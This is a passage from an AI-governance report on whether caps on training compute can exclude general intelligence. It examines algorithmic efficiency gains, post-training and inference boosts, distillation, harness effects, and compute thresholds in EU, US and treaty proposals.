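If algorithms became 10 times more efficient every year, they would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. A partial explanation, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), is that some methods save more compute the larger the run.

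In experiments comparing small transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a moderate loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Most of the other improvements tested, such as better activation functions, reduced compute by about the same share at every size, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

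They extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023 and estimated that the innovations since 2012 had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this reduction came from just two changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In small runs, all the innovations together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100, which over eleven years is at most 1.5 times a year, half the usual estimate.

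If this is right, modern methods help a small run much less than the headline rates suggest, so the run is easier to exclude. The same effect can make a larger run harder to exclude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method needs 10 times less compute for what used to take 10^20 FLOP, and 1,000 times less for what used to take 10^28. A run of 10^19 FLOP with the new method then matches an old run of 10^20, whereas a 1,000-fold gain would have made it match one of 10^22. But if T used to take 10^28 FLOP, it now takes 10^25. A regulator who had measured the gain only in small experiments would estimate that T takes 10^27 FLOP and wrongly exclude a run of 10^26.

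The rate also depends on the method used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because they are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size. A requirement based on modern transformers might therefore hardly change for years and then drop suddenly when someone invents a better architecture, and nobody could schedule reductions in a compute cap to match that.

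These results come from networks with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out improvements in data and post-training. I have more confidence in the finding that gains can depend on scale than in any particular figure for a large run.

### How quickly a bound expires

If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

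R(t) = R(0) / g^t

and a margin of M, the ratio of the requirement to the run, lasts for

t = log M / log g

years. Suppose R is 10^28 FLOP and a regulator permits runs of up to 10^26, a hundredth of that.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Years until it falls tenfold | Years until a hundredfold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 |
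| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Algorithmic progress should be counted from the date of the methods behind the estimate of R, not from the date of the argument. If R comes from models that are eighteen months old, it is already about 5 times too high at the slowest rate in the table. At the fastest rate it is about 465 times too high, which already exceeds the hundredfold margin when the argument is made.

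Once a run has started, the argument that it used too little compute to produce general intelligence weakens slowly, because the run uses the methods its developer had at the start, and later discoveries can improve the finished model only through further training or better use. A permanent compute cap loses some of its margin every year because new runs can use better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that for inspectors to detect training to a given level of capability, the amount of compute they monitor has to grow over time or be large from the beginning.

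The margin shrinks even faster if the argument is about each year's largest run, because compute budgets grow too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the growth in compute for the largest runs at 5 times a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this makes effective compute grow 15 times a year, which uses up a hundredfold margin in 1.7 years.

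A cautious regulator would assume a rate of algorithmic progress near the top of the plausible range. If the compute requirement falls 50-fold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, a hundredfold margin lasts about fourteen months, so the regulator would have to review the cap at least once a year.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, though the exact figures are uncertain. Earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that another such step would have taken 10^27 FLOP.

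GPT-5 was nevertheless the better model on many tasks. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The difference is about a typical year of progress at the frontier.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having learned to get much more out of post-training. To illustrate, it supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in its main run and $2 million in post-training. With the new techniques for training reasoning models, OpenAI could have gotten the same performance by spending $20 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI then expanded post-training on a smaller model, probably because competition left it too little time to do the same with a larger one.

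GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. If someone in March 2025 had set T slightly above GPT-4.5's ability and argued that no smaller run could reach it, they would have been proved wrong within months. The argument from precedent therefore holds only if both the main run and post-training stay the same. A regulator who ranked models by training compute would also have examined GPT-4.5 more closely than its more capable successor.

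A broader count of compute might have given a different ranking. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. It also asks whether a model's total should include the compute of any larger model that wrote some of its training text. If a regulator counted experiments, developers would find it harder to evade the rule by moving work out of the final run, but the regulator could no longer calculate the total from the plan for one run.

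### Is there a floor?

Efficiency can't keep improving forever at these rates. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to match its abilities fell by a factor of 60 every year, after five years it would be about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, which a single modern chip can perform in twelve seconds. The decline has to slow before then, but nobody knows when.

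For some classical problems, mathematicians know the minimum amount of computation required. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs about 19 million. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) found that researchers improved 34% of the then-known families of algorithms in the 1970s, and that the share fell in later decades. One possible reason is that some of the algorithms were already optimal.

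Nobody has proved a useful minimum for the compute needed to train a generally intelligent system. The human brain shows only that the minimum is no higher than the lifetime figure of about 10^23 to 10^24 operations. If known methods require 10^28 FLOP, the requirement can still fall at least ten-thousandfold. A ten-thousandfold drop would take about eight years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, or just over two years if it fell by a factor of 60.

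The historical data don't show an approaching floor either. Ho and colleagues compared rates of progress before and after several dates between 2016 and 2020 and found no sign of a slowdown, although they had too few models to detect a small one.

### The compute needed to find better methods

A compute cap might slow the decline in the compute requirement by making new methods harder to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimated how much computation the original experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

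Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all its experiments and trained each model on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and didn't require training a whole model. But some of these nine, such as methods for spreading a run over many chips, needed a lot of hardware.

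Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP. About half would also have been possible if each project had been limited to eight H100s, a standard AI chip in 2023. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Suppose a cap blocks half of all future innovations, and the blocked ones are as valuable as the rest. Efficiency would then grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, a year instead of 3. A hundredfold margin would last 8.4 years instead of 4.2, which is a useful delay, though the cap would still expire.

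The effect could be larger. Barnett counted only reported experiments, which leaves out failures and later full-scale tests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that, according to media reports, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If the best methods show their advantage only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, researchers under a cap might overlook them. The compute used to develop innovations has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation that needs substantial compute will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, so a cap near that level could block more innovations than it would have in the past.

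But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and look for methods that suit small runs. A cap on the size of each run would also still allow them thousands of small experiments. Barnett's limit is much stricter because it applies to a researcher's total operations. The transformer is a good reason not to expect too much from either kind of cap, because its inventors found it with little compute even though its advantage grows with scale.

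AI systems that do research could make the compute requirement fall faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that improving algorithms is mostly intellectual work, which AI might automate relatively early. Epoch AI describes the usual way to model this, which centers on how much efficiency rises when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each improvement helps the automated researchers enough to make the next one come faster. Existing estimates include values both above and below a doubling. They also mostly ignore the possibility that large gains require larger training runs, which would hold back automated researchers as much as human ones.

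According to Epoch AI's essay, runaway progress is possible but less likely than not. The essay gives about a 15% chance of an extreme case in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in one year. At that rate, a hundredfold margin would last less than five months.

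## Computation spent outside the training run

Premise 4 is that nothing anyone does to or with the model after the run closes the gap between that run and threshold T. Developers now put much of their effort into closing such gaps by training the model further, letting it reason for longer and running many copies of it together. A small run can also train a model on a larger model's answers, which makes it more capable than the run's FLOP count suggests.

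### Gains from prompting, tools and fine-tuning

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express such improvements as extra training compute. Suppose a model trained with C operations scores 40% on a test, and 55% once it has a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need C' operations to score 55%, the compute-equivalent gain is

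C' / C

A gain of 5 means that the calculator improves performance on this test as much as multiplying the training compute by five would. Davidson and colleagues worked out the gains from other researchers' published results.

| Technique | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
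| Fine-tuning it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Rating 100 candidate solutions and submitting the best | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning it to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. These figures describe earlier models. Many of the techniques are now built in, so the table doesn't show how much anyone could still improve today's models.

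Many of the gains are also lower bounds. If a small model with tools beats a model trained with 20 times the compute, the gain is more than 20-fold, but it could be 25-fold or 200-fold. Premise 4 requires an upper bound on what later work can add, which a list of past successes can't provide.

On the other hand, the gains are narrow. More training compute improves almost everything a model does, while a calculator mostly improves arithmetic. If T requires 60% success in each of fifty professions, the model has to reach 60% even in its weakest one. Combining methods also helps some subjects much more than others. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth about 5 times the compute on science and engineering tests and over 67 times on mathematics. When the model also made many attempts and submitted its most common answer, the combined gain was worth over 6 times the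 compute on science and engineering and over 2,000 times on mathematics.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has grown from a small part of training into a large one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as the main run. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that its Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run, so counting only the main run would miss about half of the total.

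Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts how the score rises with the compute C spent on reinforcement learning:

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling it approaches, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. With invented values of R0 = 20%, A = 60%, Cmid = 2,000 chip-hours and B = 1, the model scores 40% after 2,000 chip-hours, 52% after 8,000 and 56% after 18,000, and never exceeds 60%.

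In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the score at 100,000. Three separate runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other. So a developer who has started reinforcement learning can estimate where that recipe's score will level off.

This isn't enough to support premise 4, because the ceiling applies only to one recipe used on one model. In one experiment, computing the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it, and a larger model had a much higher ceiling. A ceiling of 61% doesn't show that the next recipe will have the same ceiling.

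The curve also can't be fitted before reinforcement learning begins. Khatri and colleagues left out roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours because the early scores made the fit unstable. If a model almost never succeeds for a long time and then improves sharply, as in the programming puzzles described earlier, the flat part contains no information about the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues tested the model on problems from the same collection it had trained on, and left tasks in which a model acts over many turns to future work.

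Closing a large gap with reinforcement learning may also take a lot of computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared charts of OpenAI's reasoning models. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

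The early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers had been using so little for it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as the main run, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. If it already uses as much as the main run, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that developers can't keep making such increases for long, and a regulator who counts post-training compute would notice them.

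Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure is based on a few points in charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute-axis numbers. It adds that better recipes can change the slope, and that Khatri and colleagues' recipe gives a slope more than twice as steep as a common older method does. I would therefore not rely on reinforcement learning's compute requirements to limit what it can add.

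### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model that writes out its reasoning can perform far more steps than a single pass through the network allows. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates that increasing compute per answer tenfold improves performance as much as increasing training compute three- to tenfold. The gains often level off after compute per answer has grown by a few factors of ten. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more compute per answer.

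*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship at MIRI, tested this concern on public benchmark results. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The essay gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

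Either exchange rate is close to Ord's. If it held over the whole range, 10,000 times as much inference would be worth roughly 700 or 2,900 times as much training, depending on the rate, and Ord's example assumes 1,000. But models may be unable to make good use of that much inference, which counts against his example. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from more inference among the models released in every half-year studied, and models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens. However, the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so a limit measured on last year's models may be too low for next year's.

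The benefit also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens. On a test of agents that use tools, the smaller one gained more. Overall, the larger model had the advantage on harder tests. This gives some support to the argument that a small run is safe, since general intelligence requires the ability to do hard tasks. But a comparison of two models is only limited evidence.

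Users can also let the model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 460. Someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program, and much harder for a diagnosis or a business plan. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis and most of Ord's estimates leave out repeated attempts, so both may understate what can be achieved with computation spent running a model.

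### Learning from a larger model

Suppose a developer uses distillation, training a small "student" model with 10^23 FLOP to imitate a larger "teacher" that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The student's count is accurate but leaves out the teacher's computation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations improved it about as much as using ten times the training compute, while adding only 2.5% to the compute used. Distillation is a problem for premise 3 as well as premise 4, because the student can benefit from the teacher during the main training run.

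Distillation can only transfer abilities that some model already has. Epoch AI also thinks that models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities as agents, however they learn. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which makes them look closer to their teachers than they are.

A developer might get past the teacher's level by alternating distillation with longer reasoning. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go.

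1. The network plays against itself with the help of a search through possible moves, which makes it stronger but slower.
2. Training adjusts the network to choose the moves that the search found, so it plays better even without searching.
3. The improved network guides a new search, which is stronger than the last one.

According to Ord, AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go, and within 72 hours it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it played at a professional level without any search. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so every game gives the network a reliable signal that most human work doesn't provide. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no company was known to have made AlphaGo Zero's training method work for language models.

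Ruiloba Portilla considers this a more serious threat to compute limits than longer reasoning alone. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, so it is getting cheap to generate good reasoning for a student model to learn from. Public data doesn't show whether companies already use such a loop.

### Many copies

A group of copies might reach T even though a single copy can't. They can divide a project, work on its parts at the same time and check each other's results. Davidson and colleagues describe agents that assign tasks to copies of themselves and learn from mistakes. One such system had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but used about 80 times as much computation per answer.

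Running more copies of a model helps less when the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three copies answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and they submit the majority answer. The group is right 97% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 90% of the time, no better than one copy, if all three always fail on the same questions. Copies of one model share all their parameters, so they probably share many of their mistakes. Some work also can't be divided among copies, because each step depends on the result of the last.

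There is little evidence on larger groups. Ord mentions two capable swarms of OpenAI agents in 2026, one with 1,200 members, and asks how a swarm's power grows with its size. Without an answer, nobody can extrapolate from ten copies to a million. T should therefore specify how many copies may work together, or at least how much computation they may use in total. Otherwise, an argument about one copy doesn't cover the way people will use the model.

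### One model with two scores

The clearest recent example of a gain after training needed no extra computation. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its collection of unfamiliar games, using two harnesses, which are programs that pass information between a model and its task. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories so that the model could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different levels of reasoning effort, with costs rounded here to the nearest hundred dollars.

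| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort, but the gap is large at every level. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the second, the Provider Adapter. A limit on the computation used to run the model wouldn't have prevented the gain in score.

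OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

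Suppose T had been 80% on ARC-AGI-3, and a developer had correctly predicted that Astra would score about 63% with the Standard harness. The conclusion that Astra would stay below T would still have been wrong. The second harness may only reveal what the model could already do, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its products. Even so, the developer needed to rule out a score above 80% in any set-up that users might choose.

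Training still matters with a better harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% even with its improved settings, although on different games from Astra's. Nobody can say how much extra training compute would match Astra's gain, because that would require testing larger versions of Astra with the Standard harness. ARC-AGI-3 also depends heavily on remembering what happened earlier in a game, so better memory may help less on other tasks.

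### What a full count would include

Suppose a regulator limits each training run to 10^25 FLOP. A company reports a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but its system draws on much more computation than that.

| Source of computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Final run, including reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^24 |
| Parent model, whose parameters the run starts from | 9 × 10^24 |
| Teacher model, trained before the limit existed | 5 × 10^25 |
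| Synthetic data, meaning text that the teacher wrote for the run | 2 × 10^24 |
| Three failed runs | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| A year of use on 10,000 chips | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Total | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The total is about 36 times the reported run and 22 times the limit, even though every run after the limit took effect stayed below it. Use is the largest item, which is plausible, since Ord notes that major AI companies were already starting to spend more compute on serving customers than on training.

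But the total is the wrong figure for testing premise 3. The failed runs may have helped the company choose a method, but R, like the lifetime estimate for the brain, leaves out the search for a method. Someone comparing one run with R should therefore leave out the failed runs, although a regulator who wants to limit research should count them.

The comparison should include the compute used to train the parent model, because the new run continues that training. It should also include the compute the teacher model used to generate training text. How much of the teacher's own training to include is harder to decide. Including all of it probably overstates what the student learned, but it is the cautious choice when the aim is to rule out general intelligence. Compute used to run the finished model needs a separate limit or an exchange rate such as Ord's, because a FLOP used on one answer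 is not equivalent to a FLOP used in training.

R and the run's total have to be counted by the same rule. If someone estimated R from models trained from scratch on human writing, a run that starts from a parent model and learns from a teacher will look much too small unless its total includes the computation spent on both. The rule also needs a stopping point. Teachers learned from earlier teachers, and ordinary web pages now contain text written by many models, so tracing every source back would bring nearly every large model ever trained into the count.

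A developer's training records can show whether a run started from random parameters or from an older model, and inspectors could check them, as Shavit proposed. The origin of the training text is harder to verify. The records contain the text but may not identify its author, and a company could buy a dataset without knowing that a much larger model had written it.

### How well premise 4 can be defended

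The defence of using training compute is that every route has limits, and developers can measure or restrict several of them. Even Ord has softened his warning. In February 2025, he wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that spending more computation when models are used could derail governance by training-compute thresholds. By October he wrote only that it could "potentially undermine" them, and that the most capable systems would probably still need a lot of compute.

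Post-training is the easiest to handle, because a developer can include its compute in the total. MIRI's draft treaty would cap it separately. Longer reasoning and cooperating copies both use chips, so a single compute budget can limit both. If T requires a system to cost no more than a human professional, as in the threshold proposed earlier, very long reasoning may be too expensive to qualify. If an ordinary answer costs ten cents, one that takes 10,000 times as much computation costs $1,000. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the same performance would cost between $10 and $40 after two years, so price would not rule it out for long.

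The defence is weakest where an improvement takes little compute or leaves no record. Astra's second harness made runs cheaper, and people may be unable to tell from a dataset that a larger model wrote it. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so once a developer publishes a model's parameters, thousands of people can try improvements it never considered. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can at least restrict tools, limit computation per user and withdraw access when someone finds a better technique.

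How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. The first example in this report allowed a factor of ten for post-training and use combined, which looks too small given the evidence here. Individual techniques from 2023 exceeded that factor on particular tests, and longer reasoning may add another factor of ten or more. Precedent still supports ruling out general intelligence for very small runs, because people have spent years adding tools, prompts and fine-tuning to older models of that size without producing it. That support is weaker when a small run can learn from a teacher far more capable than any those older models had.

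## Compute limits in law and treaty proposals

Governments and treaty drafters use limits on training compute in two ways. A filter picks out large runs, whose developers must notify a regulator, test the model or publish a safety plan. A cap forbids runs above a stated size and allows smaller ones.

A cap therefore involves two decisions, forbidding large runs and allowing smaller ones. A reasonable suspicion that large runs are dangerous is enough to justify forbidding them, but allowing smaller runs because they can't produce general intelligence requires an exclusion argument with all four premises. A filter doesn't require this argument, because its users don't have to claim that the remaining models are safe.

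### The European filters

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a training run of more than 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that the model can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. "General-purpose" here means that a model can do many different tasks competently, which is far less than general intelligence. Training a model with a billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is only an indication, so a model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose.

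The second figure, 10^25 FLOP, is in the EU's AI Act of 2024. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the Act presumes that a model above this figure poses systemic risk because its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also place a model below the figure in this category because of its number of users, for example, or the quality of its data, so the Act does not treat every such model as safe.

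A provider can rebut the presumption by giving well-supported reasons why its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler mention model evaluations and risk assessments as suitable evidence. If the rebuttal succeeds, the provider can stop the extra evaluations and drop the precautions it has already taken.

The duty to notify begins when a provider learns that a run will cross 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training starts. At that point there is no finished model to test, so a provider who wants to contest the presumption has to predict the model's abilities, probably from smaller models. This resembles an exclusion argument, but the provider only has to show that the planned model will be less capable than the best existing models, which can be true whether or not those models are generally intelligent.

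The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without new legislation, but its 2025 guidelines kept it. The largest runs of 2025 and 2026 probably used 10 to 100 times that much compute. Heim and Koessler think the Act is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, so the figure would have to rise as those models grow.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to tell the government about runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations.

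Under SB 53, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law imposes similar duties. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before training.

The revenue test shows that these laws have little to do with ruling out general intelligence. Two companies could do identical training runs and have different duties because one earns more. That makes sense if the aim is to put the heaviest paperwork on companies that can afford it, but revenue has no bearing on what a model can do.

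### Is compute a good enough filter?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Scaling laws describe past models and may not hold for future ones. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten report that researchers with this concern prefer thresholds that combine several measures. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was more capable on many tasks, which supports Hooker's case.

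Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with abilities, and abilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. As an invented example, if each correlation were 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through this chain, compute's correlation with risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that the alternatives are worse as a first filter. A developer can calculate compute before training, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. With a given training method, a developer can't reduce compute without making the model less capable, but it can deliberately lower the model's score on a particular test. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chips for a run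 of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 FLOP about $70 million.

Regulators use crude filters in other fields too. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, but this does not imply that smaller platforms are harmless.

This defence works for a filter because its mistakes are fairly minor. If the filter flags a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing. If it misses a dangerous one, other laws still apply, and in the EU the Commission can add the model to the list. Hooker's objection is much more serious for a cap, because an obsolete cap lets developers do dangerous runs that people believe are safe.

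Regulators may also need to move a filter and a cap in opposite directions. They might raise a filter if they learn that the models it covers are harmless, or if cheaper chips bring too many small companies under it. They have to lower a cap meant to exclude general intelligence as training methods become more efficient.

### Caps in treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them name compute thresholds: MIRI's draft treaty; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), in which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues call for a "pause button" for large training runs; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table also includes a 2023 proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil for a global compute cap.

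| Proposal | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Cap on a run (FLOP) | Cap on speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | – | 10^21 | – |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^22 | 10^24 | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^20 |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 limit in the third row as a prohibition, but it is less strict than that. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny when a developer crosses it.

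Treaties can also use compute thresholds as filters. Scholefield and colleagues recommend an agreement under which national AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development. Other drafts set several thresholds. For example, Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty would allow training runs above 10^23 FLOP only in a joint international laboratory and ban those above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP altogether.

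### Reasons for the figures

Drafters mostly justify a particular figure by referring to existing models and practical enforcement. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that compute should be limited because developers can test for known dangers but not for those nobody has thought of. This argument supports having a limit but doesn't show that it should be 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24 or 10^26.

They do propose a way to adjust the limit afterwards. Experts would track a broad set of ability tests and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. For example, if a score that used to take 10^25 FLOP now took 2 × 10^24, a limit of 10^25 might fall to 2 × 10^24. This would keep the limit at roughly the same level of ability, but the initial limit would still have to be right.

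The 2023 figure of 10^21 FLOP is about 1/300 of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, so a cap at this level would forbid many runs that are probably harmless, judging by past runs. But it would also leave a wide safety margin in case better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

### A total and a speed limit

Aguirre's proposal combines a total of 10^27 FLOP with a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. Dividing the first by the second gives the shortest time in which a developer could reach the total:

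10^27 FLOP / 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 s

Under Aguirre's proposed speed limit, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 10^7 seconds, or about four months. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is ten times lower, so the same run would take at least three years. Each proposal keeps its ratio of total compute to speed at the lower level where licensing begins. Aguirre, for example, pairs 10^25 FLOP with 10^18 FLOP/s, which again gives 10^7 seconds.

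If the only limit were on total compute, someone with an enormous cluster, a group of connected chips, could exceed it within days, before inspectors noticed. Limiting the cluster's speed to 10^20 FLOP/s gives inspectors months to discover an illegal run. The limit on the total is also needed, because a developer could otherwise stay under the speed limit, train for years and reach any total.

A speed limit also affects premise 4, because a slower cluster can run fewer copies of the finished model. But 10^20 FLOP/s is 100,000 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain. If a model could do a person's intellectual work with as much computation as a brain, the cluster could run 100,000 copies at human speed. A speed limit can slow down a violation or reduce the number of copies, but it doesn't rule out general intelligence.

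The 10^27 cap is also at the top of the likely range for the largest runs so far. Developers could therefore repeat nearly every past run if they kept to the speed limit. If any of those runs produced general intelligence, as some people claim of GPT-6 Astra, the cap would probably allow others to produce it too.

### The MIRI draft

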